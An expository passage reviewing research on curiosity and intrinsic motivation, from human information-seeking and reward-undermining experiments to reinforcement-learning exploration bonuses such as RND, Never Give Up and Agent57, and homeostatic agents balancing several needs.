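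People still asked to see the limit on 52% of the trials in which the balloon survived, compared with 40% of those in which it burst. On a scale from −10 to 10, their mood afterwards averaged −0.42 when they had looked and +0.47 when they had not. The more points they found they had missed, the worse they felt, which makes it unlikely that they had simply chosen to look when already gloomy. Savouring can't easily explain their curiosity either, because there was rarely any good news to look forward to.

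The caudate and the dopamine-rich midbrain were more active when people decided to look than when they declined. Lau and colleagues take this as evidence that information can attract people as food and money do, even when it brings regret. The differences were modest (about 0.4 standard deviations), and there was none in the nucleus accumbens. The information was also meant to be useless but had some use, because a player who saw many of the random limits could learn roughly how far it was safe to pump. People averaged 5.1 pumps when the average limit was 6.1, and they pumped slightly more after seeing a large missed opportunity. They earned no bonus for their points, but they may still have wanted to play well.

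Reward alone doesn't explain why people want some answers and ignore others. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) points out that encyclopedias would be addictive if every gap in knowledge made people curious. It proposes that people first judge whether the missing knowledge is new, relevant and something they could cope with. For example, someone who could leave an unfaithful spouse may want to know about an affair, while someone who can't afford to leave may prefer not to find out.

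### How interest grows

Murayama (2022), in *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition*, tries to explain both why people want to know things and why money can weaken that desire. In this framework, knowledge is a reward, and the brain learns to seek it the same way it learns to seek food or money. But unlike a meal, an answer often raises new questions, makes the topic seem more important and makes further answers easier to understand.

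The growth in questions can be put into a simple formula. Suppose a topic has N facts, of which a learner knows K, and any two facts are connected with probability α. If each connection between a known and an unknown fact counts as a gap the learner could notice, the expected number of gaps is

gaps = αK(N − K)

With 30 facts and α = 0.3, someone who knows 5 facts has 37.5 gaps, someone who knows 15 has 67.5, and someone who knows 25 has 37.5 again. A trivia question with a single self-contained answer leaves no gaps, which may be why such questions make curiosity look more like hunger than it is.

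Murayama cites an experiment in which students read up to ten facts about little-known countries. Their interest rose as they read about countries that interested them at the start, and they soon moved on from the others. This fits the framework, but the students decided when to stop, so those who kept reading may have been the ones who happened to find the later facts interesting.

The framework also predicts that money can prevent interest from developing. Money is easy to notice and its value is obvious, whereas the pleasure of understanding something has to come from the learner. Murayama suggests that the brain therefore gives priority to money when both are available.

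### Three explanations of the undermining effect

Murayama proposes a version of the idea that pay and interest compete for one value signal. On this view, a large payment weakens the brain's response to how interesting the task is, and the response takes time to recover.

Lepper and his colleagues favoured the explanation that an expected reward changes what children believe about their own motives. People often infer their motives from their behaviour, so a child who remembers drawing for a certificate may conclude that she doesn't much like drawing. A child who got the certificate as a surprise has no reason to think so. A small payment can have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, people paid $1 to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable later rated the task as more enjoyable than people paid $20 did, perhaps because a dollar was too little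 to explain why they had said it.

Deci and Ryan attribute the effect to a loss of autonomy. In their theory, people need to feel that they act by choice, and a reward that feels controlling takes that feeling away. People usually learn from praise that they are good at something, without feeling controlled, so praise can increase their interest.

All three explanations fit the drawing study, because only the promised certificate could distract the children while they drew, give them another reason to draw or make them feel controlled. Other experiments could separate them:

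| | Promised pay that stops | Surprise pay | Strict deadline, no pay | Pay on terms the person chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for one signal | Interest falls | No fall | No fall | Interest falls |
| Changed belief | Interest falls | No fall | Interest falls | Interest falls |
| Loss of autonomy | Interest falls | No fall | Interest falls | Little or no fall |
| Agent that adds its rewards | No fall below the unpaid level | No fall | No fall | No fall below the unpaid level |

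The brain scans would support the competition explanation if the loss of striatal activity were reliable, but Ayabe's results make that doubtful. More than one explanation could be right, since a conspicuous payment may both draw attention away from the task and make people feel controlled.

### An agent that adds its rewards

An agent that learns from the sum of task reward and intrinsic reward should not show the undermining effect merely because its pay stops. Suppose each round of a game gives the agent 0.4 in interest, pay adds 1.0, and the agent considers only the present round. Its estimate of the value of playing settles at 1.4. When the pay stops, the reward drops to 0.4. If the agent corrects half of its error after each round, the estimate falls to 0.9, then 0.65, then about 0.53, approaching 0.4 but never going below it. If resting is worth 0.3, the agent keeps playing, as it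 would if it had never been paid.

Competition produces undermining only if pay changes the interest itself or the weight the agent gives it. If the payment had halved β, the weight on intrinsic reward, and β were slow to recover, the game would be worth 0.2 after the pay ended, so the agent would rest. A programmer could easily build this in, but in the ordinary sum β doesn't depend on how much the task pays.

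A standard learning algorithm has no counterpart to a changed belief or a loss of autonomy. The agent stores how much reward followed its actions, but not why it acted or whether someone was trying to control it. A promised reward and a surprise reward of the same size would both raise its estimate of the value of drawing, but the children responded to the two quite differently.

However, an artificial agent can lose interest after a reward for another reason. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition between striatal learning systems*, built an agent with two ways of choosing actions. A planner used a model of the world to look ahead and received an intrinsic reward when that model changed, as a measure of learning progress. A faster habit system remembered only which actions had paid off and received no such reward.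 The agent consulted the planner only if

value of better information > average reward × time needed to plan

When rewards are frequent, time spent planning costs more, so the habit system takes over.

The agent lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a toy monkey and boxes that turned music on and off. It earned a reward of 1 for getting the music on and the light off. Every action carried a small penalty, except doing nothing, which earned a tiny reward. When the researchers cut most of the goal's value after 50 rounds, the agent became much less active than one that had never had a goal. Habit had kept it on the same route to the reward, where it had already learned nearly everything. When the reward shrank, the planner took over again, but there was nothing nearby left to learn, so the agent did nothing.

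This model reproduces the undermining effect without any belief about motives or need for autonomy, but the result depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The planner counted only what the agent might learn from its next action. When Boedecker and colleagues let it plan for later chances to learn, activity dropped much less. They preferred the short-sighted version because it matched the human findings, so the match isn't independent evidence that people work this way. The account also doesn't fit the drawing study well, since one short session is hardly enough to form a habit or to exhaust what a child can do with felt-tip pens.

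If an earlier reward has left the agent with no more learning progress to make in familiar parts of the playroom, a new toy should make it active again at once. But a child who has come to believe she draws only for certificates might still ignore new pens.

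## Game-playing agents with a separate exploration reward

An agent in a small playroom soon reaches its goal by accident, but such accidents are too rare to rely on in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about an explorer in a maze of underground rooms. The first level has 24 rooms with moving skulls, disappearing bridges and locked doors, and even an excellent player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

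An agent trained on the score alone learns nothing until it has scored. If all its value estimates start at zero, a move that earns nothing produces a reward prediction error of 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent becomes no more or less likely to repeat the move. By 2018, good agents with no special method of exploring reliably scored about 2,500 points by learning from the few rewards near the start, compared with 4,753 for the average human player.

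An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar places. A simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. But counting visits fails in a video game because almost every screen differs from the others by at least a few pixels, so n is nearly always 1. An earlier method estimated how often the agent had seen similar screens, and an agent that used it explored 15 of the 24 rooms.

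### Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues found a simpler way to measure how unfamiliar a screen is. Their method, Random Network Distillation (RND), uses two neural networks that receive the same screen. The first, called the target, gets random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second, called the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens that the agent has visited. The bonus for reaching a screen s′ is the predictor's squared error:

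i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Here f(s′) is the target's output and f̂(s′) is the predictor's. Suppose the target outputs 0.2 and −0.5 for a new room, and the predictor outputs 0.5 and −0.1. The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If the predictor outputs 0.2 and −0.4 after many visits, the bonus falls to 0.01.

The method works because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of it. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible screen, and the bonus would then vanish even in rooms the agent had never entered, but ordinary training did not generalise that far in the digit test.

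RND computes its bonus from a prediction error, but the bonus measures novelty, because the predictor estimates a fixed function of the current screen rather than what will happen next. A repeatedly tossed coin therefore can't keep earning the agent a bonus for long, since the predictor soon learns the only two pictures, heads and tails. Burda and colleagues considered rewards for learning progress too computationally demanding at the scale they needed.

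### Two value estimates

The RND agent learns one value estimate for the game's score, V_E, and another for the bonus, V_I. Its overall estimate is their sum:

V = V_E + V_I

One reason to estimate the values of the two rewards separately is that they should be handled differently at game over. Burda and colleagues imagine a player called Alice who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If game over ended all her future discoveries, she would be too afraid of failing to try. In fact she can start again, and failing only means the boredom of replaying the beginning. V_I, the value estimate for the exploration reward, therefore includes bonuses from later games. V_E, the estimate for the game's own reward, includes only rewards before game over, because otherwise the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat this forever.

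The two estimates can also discount future rewards at different rates. In the main experiments, the discount factor was 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus. A point 300 steps away is then worth 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74, while a bonus of the same size at that distance is worth only about 0.05. A single ordinary estimate could not replace both because it uses only one discount factor.

The agent has separate sources of reward and separate value estimates, but only one set of action preferences. For each reward, the learning algorithm calculates how much better or worse things went than the value estimate predicted, then adds the two results and adjusts the probability of each action based on the total. Because the action preferences combine both rewards, a designer who wanted a less curious agent would have to train it again.

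Burda and colleagues compared RND with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The table shows average final scores on six games in which rewards are hard to find:

| Game | No bonus | Next-screen error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
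| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 rooms, and one long run visited all 24. Even agents that never received the score found more than half the rooms. They also earned points, because some rooms are behind locked doors and the game gives points for the keys that open them.

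When both rewards stopped at game over and had the same discount factor, an agent with one value estimate did slightly better than an agent with two. Burda and colleagues had expected the second estimate to help, because each reward would give the network its own training signal. Letting the exploration bonus continue past game over, which requires two estimates, increased the number of rooms found but left the score about the same.

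Estimating the two rewards separately became useful when they needed different discount factors. Raising the factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, while raising the factor for the bonus as well made it worse. This evidence is tentative because it rests on five runs per setting, and when the researchers later ran the best setting ten times with newer code, the results were quite different. They think a single early choice, such as going left or right from the first room, can decide how a whole run turns out.

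### A bonus that renews itself

The RND bonus fades as the predictor improves. Once a room has become familiar, nothing draws the agent back to it, even if an unexplored passage leads out of it. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed a bonus that starts afresh in every game:

i = L / √n

Here n is roughly the number of times the agent has been in a similar state during the current game. L is a factor between 1 and 5 from RND that falls as the state becomes familiar over the whole of training. Suppose L is 4 for a room that is new to the agent. The reward is 4 on the first visit and 2 on the fourth. Thousands of games later, L has fallen to 1, but the first visit in each new game still earns a reward of 1.

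Because the bonus never disappears, an agent that learned from a fixed sum would never stop exploring. The researchers therefore trained one network on 32 versions of the sum e + βi, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3. The network takes β as an input and estimates the value of each action for that weight. The agent explores with all 32 weights but sets β to 0 when it plays for its final score.

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent trained with β fixed at 0.3 scored −9.4. The agent trained with 32 values of β scored 19.6, close to the 20.9 that the same learner achieved with no bonus. The full agent also averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where earlier agents without human demonstrations or other special help had never scored above zero. It crossed 14 rooms before receiving its first reward. However, it trained on 35 billion frames, against about 2 billion in most of the RND experiments,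 so the two methods' scores are not a fair comparison of their bonuses.

Never Give Up can give the exploration bonus different weights, but for each weight β, its network outputs a single estimate per action that combines task value and exploration value. In Breakout and Beam Rider, the agent with 32 values of β scored well below the same learner without a bonus, even with β set to 0. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected that what the shared network had learned about the bonus was interfering with what it had learned about the score.

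### Agent57

Later in 2020, much the same team split the network in two. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, trained one network on the score and another on the bonus, and combined their estimates for an action a in a state x only when the agent chose what to do:

Q(x, a) = Q_E(x, a) + β Q_I(x, a)

Q_E is the action's expected future score, and Q_I is its expected future bonus. The two rewards have separate sources and separate value estimates, which are combined only when the agent chooses an action. The estimates are not entirely independent, because both networks estimate what will follow if the agent keeps choosing actions by the combined total.

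The researchers demonstrated the advantage in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with a single coin. Taking the coin earned 1 point and ended the episode. An agent rewarded only for points should go straight to the coin, while one rewarded mostly for novelty should visit all the other squares first. A single network had to represent both strategies, and it failed increasingly often to learn the direct route as the weight on the novelty bonus grew. Two networks learned that route at much higher weights.

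The Atari game Surround poses a similar problem, because trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start, whereas wandering keeps producing new positions. Agent57 scored 9.50, near the maximum of 10. A version with one shared network scored −7.57, little better than random play. On a set of ten difficult games, removing the separate networks lowered Agent57's performance by more than 20%.

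Agent57 also learned how much to explore. At the start of each game, a simple algorithm picked one of 32 combinations of β and discount factor, favouring those that had recently brought the highest scores. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, the preferred setting moved from exploration towards scoring during training, while in Hero a high weight on the bonus remained best throughout. The choice depended only on the game's score, so the algorithm favoured exploration only when it led to more points.

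Agent57 was the first agent trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a widely used test set. It passed the benchmark in the last game, Skiing, only after 78 billion frames, or about 40 years of play at the console's normal speed. Later agents needed far fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in the game Alien, a newer agent called MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion.

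### Changing the weight

Suppose Agent57 must choose between two actions. The first leads to a point and nothing new, and the second leads to an unexplored corridor with no points:

| | Task value | Exploration value | Total at β = 0 | Total at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second action | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

When the weight β is 0, the agent takes the point, and when it is 0.5, the agent enters the corridor. The choice changes when β passes one third. Because the agent has stored all four values, it can switch as soon as β changes, like an animal that has drunk enough and goes straight from the spout to the window.

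An agent that learned only the merged values at β = 0.5 has the same problem as the animal that stored only totals. If a designer now wants it to ignore novelty, the agent cannot tell whether its value of 1.5 for the second action came from 0 + 0.5 × 3, which would make the action worthless now, or from 1.5 + 0.5 × 0, which would leave it the better one. It can find out only by trying the action again without the bonus. If the action brings no points and the agent corrects a tenth of its error each time, it will enter the corridor four more times before its estimate falls below 1.

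Separate estimates are reliable only for the behaviour they were learned under, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. The corridor may be worth 3 in exploration only if the agent keeps exploring once inside. If a lower exploration weight would make the agent turn back at the first corner, the stored 3 is too high. Agent57 deals with this by learning a pair of estimates for each of its 32 settings. It can switch immediately between settings it has practised, but for a weight far from all of them, the stored values would be only approximate.

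Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that for any one weight and discount factor, learning the two values separately converges to the same action values as learning their sum, so the benefit they measured must come from the learning process. They point out that each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. This may also explain why the second estimate did not help the RND agent, which used one fixed mixture of rewards, whereas Agent57 had to learn values for 32 mixtures that sometimes required opposite behaviour.

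### Agents in front of the television

The agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen scored only 400 in Montezuma's Revenge, far less than an agent with no bonus. Burda and colleagues saw it go back and forth between two rooms. To make the game less predictable, they had programmed it to repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. At the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether its next step would carry it across, so the doorway kept producing prediction errors however often the agent went through, as a television showing random images would.

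In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), from the same laboratory, deliberately put a television in a three-dimensional maze with a prediction-error agent. The picture changed when the agent pressed a button. The television greatly slowed the agent's progress towards the reward at the end of the maze, though the agent still reached it in some long runs.

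RND removes the errors that come from random outcomes, but random noise can still give an agent an endless supply of new observations. Never Give Up tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never saw the same picture twice. An RND agent learned not to walk into the walls, which would have ended the episode, but it didn't explore. Moving back and forth between two squares gave it a new picture each time, much as the random pictures did for the people searching for money.

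In Never Give Up, the agent ignores most of this noise because another network processes the screen before novelty is measured. That network learns to infer from two successive screens which action the agent took between them. Wall colours don't help with this, so the network tends to leave them out. The agent explored the maze thoroughly, following each branch to its end before turning back.

This filter is less useful when the agent controls the noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that a curious agent with a similar filter was still vulnerable to a noisy television once it held the remote control, because its own actions then changed the picture. Counting visits to each state reliably avoided noisy televisions in simple grid worlds, but is impractical when there are too many states to count. The 2021 method instead tries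 to estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from randomness that learning cannot remove.

### When exploring does not help the score

Many video games reward the same behaviour that curiosity does. In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, without access to the score, and the better version still outscored random play in about 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, a player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the patterns of remaining bricks become more complicated. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which is already familiar, so a curious agent learns to stay alive and scores points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players through a series of new experiences. If they are right, results on Atari games overstate how useful exploration bonuses would be for tasks that nobody designed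 to be interesting.

The two rewards sometimes conflict, even in games. Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser beams. Burda and colleagues think such moments stay novel because the agent rarely survives long enough to get used to them. The agent also tended to use its keys too early. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key. To reach the final room, which is behind two of the doors, the agent must leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate points for opening them. The bonus for reaching distant rooms was too small to outweigh those points, and the agent only rarely found the right plan by chance.

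Researchers may also credit a bonus with improvements that come from other parts of an agent. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) checked for this by adding several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow. The more recent bonuses brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or across seven games known to be hard to explore. In easier games, bonuses sometimes lowered the score and could do worse than the much cruder method of occasionally taking a random action.

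The RND experiments also held the learning algorithm fixed, and the bonus more than tripled the score in Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues used a different algorithm, so the value of a bonus probably depends on the algorithm it is added to and on how long the agent trains. In both studies, bonuses helped in only a few games.

Agent57's scores support the same conclusion. Its designers also tested an agent that chose its discount factor the same way but had no exploration bonus. That agent beat the human benchmark in 54 of the 57 games and had a higher median score than Agent57. It fell short in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, which are among the hardest games to explore.

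### Making the score a constraint

A designer who doesn't know in advance whether a game needs exploration could make the bonus conditional on the score. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) does this with a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization. It trains two policies, or ways of choosing actions. The mixed policy learns from the score and the bonus, and the task policy learns from the score alone. The mixed policy should collect as much reward as it can without scoring less than the task policy. In simplified form, it maximises

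S_mixed + B_mixed + α (S_mixed − S_task)

where S is a policy's expected score, B is its expected bonus, and α sets the penalty for falling behind. The algorithm adjusts α during training, raising it when the mixed policy scores less than the task policy and lowering it when the mixed policy scores more.

Suppose the task policy scores 100. The mixed policy can either score 80 and collect a bonus of 50, or score 100 and collect a bonus of 20. If α is 0, the first option is worth 130 and the second 120, so the agent chooses the first and loses 20 points of score. If α has risen to 1, the 20-point shortfall is subtracted from the first option, which is then worth 110, while the second is still worth 120. The agent therefore chooses the second and explores only as far as it can without losing points.

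In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, both policies score nothing at first, so the penalty is zero and the bonus can guide the agent freely. The two policies take turns playing, and each learns from the other's experience. When the mixed policy finds a key, the task policy can learn to fetch it too, which raises the standard the mixed policy has to meet.

The constraint protects only the score the task policy can already achieve. If that policy is stuck at a poor score, the mixed policy may match it and still spend most of its time on skulls and laser beams. The method also needs two policies, while simply adding the rewards needs only one. Agent57 approaches the same problem by trying different weights and keeping those that score well, whereas this method compares the mixed policy with one that gets no reward for novelty.

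### Exploration bonuses in 2025 and 2026

These game-playing agents date from 2018 to 2022, but researchers still use RND as a tool and as a standard for comparison. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) calls it a prominent exploration algorithm but criticises its bonus for being hard to interpret. A count-based bonus of 1/√n falls by half between the first visit and the fourth, whereas nobody can say in advance how fast the RND bonus will fall, because that depends on how quickly the predictor learns.

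Researchers have recently applied exploration bonuses to language models and to planning problems in which the reward comes only at the end. In *Information-Theoretic Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning in Combinatorial Routing*, Xi, Ni and Wu (2026) trained agents to plan delivery routes and to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. An agent learns the length of a route only when the route is complete, so most of its steps bring no reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge. With an added bonus for information gain, the agents learned more reliably and found better routes than standard reinforcement-learning agents.

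Meng and Cui's *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026) combines novelty and prediction error in one bonus. Novelty fades with repeated visits, which should keep the agent from staying with a source of noise, while prediction error encourages it to explore what it can't yet predict. The agent explored much more efficiently than RND in Acrobot, a small simulation in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. In MountainCar, where the agent must rock an underpowered car out of a valley, the bonus was not consistently better than the alternatives.

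Both 2026 methods add the bonus to the task reward, as Schmidhuber's agent did in 1991. Their results suggest that bonuses can still help when rewards are sparse, but the test problems are small and provide little evidence of how much bonuses contribute to the most capable agents. A fixed sum may be good enough for an agent that always plans delivery routes. Agent57's more complicated design is easier to justify when the right amount of exploration varies between tasks or changes during training.

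## Agents with several needs

The right balance between an animal's rewards keeps changing, because water becomes less valuable as it drinks and food becomes more valuable the longer it goes without eating. The game-playing agents did not have this problem, since a key in Montezuma's Revenge earns the same number of points however many the agent already has. An agent that must keep itself fed, watered and warm needs a reward that depends on its own condition. Its designer must also decide whether to combine the needs into one number before the agent learns or have the agent learn about each need separately.

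### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the amount by which an outcome brings the body closer to its ideal state. They describe the body as a list of levels h, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point h*. The drive D measures how far the levels are from their set points, and reward is the fall in the drive:

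D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. Suppose n is 4, m is 2 and water is the only need. The drive is then the square of the distance from the set point, and a drink that supplies one unit of water has these values:

| Units of water below the set point | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
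| 4 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same drink is worth seven times as much to the thirsty agent as to the nearly sated one, and it harms an agent that has had enough. The drink's value declines gradually because the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. If the drive were the distance itself, every drink would be worth 1 until the agent reached its set point.

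In this formula, one need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. An agent that is two units short of water and lacks nothing else gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3 from the drink. If it is also three units short of food, the drink reduces its drive only from √(16 + 81) = 9.85 to √(1 + 81) = 9.06, so the reward is 0.79. Keramati and Gutkin see this as support for the theory, because a strong need can also make unrelated rewards less attractive to animals.

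They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, a detour doesn't change the total reward. An agent with a drive of 9 could go straight to 0 and receive 9, or let the drive rise to 16 first and receive −7 + 16, which is also 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour yields only −7 + 14.4 = 7.4, so the agent takes the direct route.

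The theory can explain why animals act before a need arises. In an earlier experiment, researchers repeatedly gave animals a cue followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was clear on the first day but disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early kept it closer to its set point.

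*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that Yoshida and colleagues found that agents rewarded simply for capturing food did not learn to regulate their internal levels.

But the formula doesn't reward new information or novelty. Once all of an agent's levels are at their set points, any change makes the agent worse off, so it has no reason to explore, whereas Harlow's monkeys solved puzzles without being offered food. A designer could treat knowledge as another level with its own set point. That would again treat curiosity as similar to hunger, and White's objection that exploration does not come from a bodily deficit would apply again.

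In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2021) propose a different way to combine curiosity with other rewards. Their agent pursues either information or reward, whichever has the larger value. Suppose a berry patch offers 5 in food and nothing to learn, while an unexplored valley offers 3 in food and 3 in information. An agent that adds the two values goes to the valley, which totals 6. Peterson and Verstynen's agent goes to the berry patch, because the best food is worth 5 and the best information only 3. They prove that this rule is optimal, but only for problems in which the agent explores for the sake of learning itself. The proof doesn't cover agents that value information only as a way to find more food.

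### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether an agent does better with a separate learner for each need. Their agent moves around a grid that contains four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It sees the resources in a three-by-three window around it and its own internal level of each resource. At each step, the agent's levels rise by the amount of each resource in the new square, and every level falls by 0.004. The resources in the grid never run out. All four internal levels start at 0.5 and have a set point of 5, so the agent begins in serious need. It has a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

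One version of the agent had a single neural network, which learned from the combined drive with exponents of 4 and 2. The other had four smaller networks, with about as many adjustable parameters in total. All four received the same information, but each was rewarded for a different need. To choose a move, the agent added the four networks' value estimates for each direction and picked the direction with the highest total. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes such learners as competing when the agent selects an action, though in this experiment their estimates were simply added.

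Learning agents usually need a period of random moves to discover what their world contains. The single-network agent did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The agent with four networks hardly needed it, and matched or beat the best single-network agents with only 1% of its moves random from the start.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the needs themselves make the agent explore. When water is low, drinking brings the largest reward, so the water network's estimates usually decide the move. The trip to the water exploits what that network has learned, but it also serves as exploration for the other three networks, which learn about squares that their own estimates would never have led the agent to visit. Once the agent has drunk enough, it goes elsewhere to meet another need.

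The agent with four networks also adapted better to a sudden change. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20, four times its set point, so that the agent could not change it. The four-network agent kept its other levels steady, while those of the single-network agent drifted and did not clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the reward formula. The stuck level is 15 units from its set point, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Moving another level from two units short to one would normally earn a reward of 3, but with the stuck level included it earns √50,641 − √50,626, or about 0.03. If the experiment still used the published formula after the change, the single network had almost no reward to learn from, while each separate network could still earn 3. A fairer test would train one network on the sum of the four separate rewards, so that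 the two agents differed only in how they learned.

The later journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reports simulations in a wider variety of environments. Agents with one learner per need again explored without a special mechanism, adapted better when the world changed, and continued to regulate themselves well as the number of needs grew. The article attributes the better adaptation and the ability to handle more needs to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representation. An agent with four internal levels, each with ten possible values, has 10,000 possible internal states, but a learner responsible only for water can mostly ignore the other three levels.

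Separate learners also have a drawback, which this experiment was unlikely to reveal. Each network calculates values as if it alone will choose every later move. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left for water, go right for food, or wait. Either trip gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the water network assigns waiting a value of 0.9, because its calculation assumes the agent will go left next. The food network assigns waiting the same value, assuming the agent will go right. When the two networks' values are added, waiting scores 1.8 and each trip scores 1, so the agent waits forever.

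At a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted value of waiting is only 1, and waiting no longer looks better than leaving. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5 for both agents because it suited the single network best, so their 2022 results provide little evidence about needs that require planning far ahead. Designers can also give each learner its own discount factor, as in the RND agent and in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*.

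### Reweighting values as needs change

Each of the four networks had to learn from experience how its value estimates should change with the agent's condition. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler arrangement. Their agent learns how much of each type of reward to expect, without regard to its present needs, and applies those needs afterwards:

V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

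V₁(x) might be the food the agent expects from state x onwards, and m₁ might be its current hunger. Each value has its own prediction error, δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x), so an unexpected drink changes the estimate for water but not the one for food.

This agent can change its preference as soon as its needs change, like the animal that went straight from the spout to the window. Millidge and colleagues use the same mechanism to reproduce the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats, which went to a lever they had learned to avoid.

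The successor representation is another design that can revalue rewards immediately. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit every state from every other. On a grid of 36 squares, that takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, whereas storing separate values for three types of reward takes only 3 × 36 = 108. Millidge and colleagues report that separate values give similar performance with much less memory. They also point out that fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs, so the mechanism may well be simple. However, an agent with separate values can revalue only the types of reward it has stored, while a successor representation can work with any new reward.

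Reward Bases has a further weakness when an agent is about to satisfy a need. It multiplies V₂(x), the total water that the agent expects to find, by the agent's present thirst. A very thirsty animal would therefore value its tenth drink from a lake as though the first nine had not reduced its thirst. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, each drink reduces the reward from the next, so an agent that looks ahead can take this into account.

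If the brain stores types of reward separately, individual dopamine neurons should respond more strongly to errors in predicting some rewards than others. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. Some neurons responded more to pictures predicting juice and others more to pictures predicting banana, in addition to signalling how much the monkey valued each reward. They call this test preliminary, and they knew of only one published experiment with suitable recordings. The brain might not need a separate group of neurons for each reward, since the model can learn the correct values even when every neuron signals a mixture of errors.

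### Adding pleasure to need

What people enjoy can differ from what they need, as when they eat chocolate after a full meal. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) studies this conflict in a simulated robot. The robot's battery held up to 50 units of energy, with a target of 30, and it could recharge at four stations on a 20-by-20 grid. In six of the 12 experiments, the robot's reward depended only on its energy. In the other six, each station also gave it a fixed amount of pleasure, from 1 to 4, whatever its battery level.

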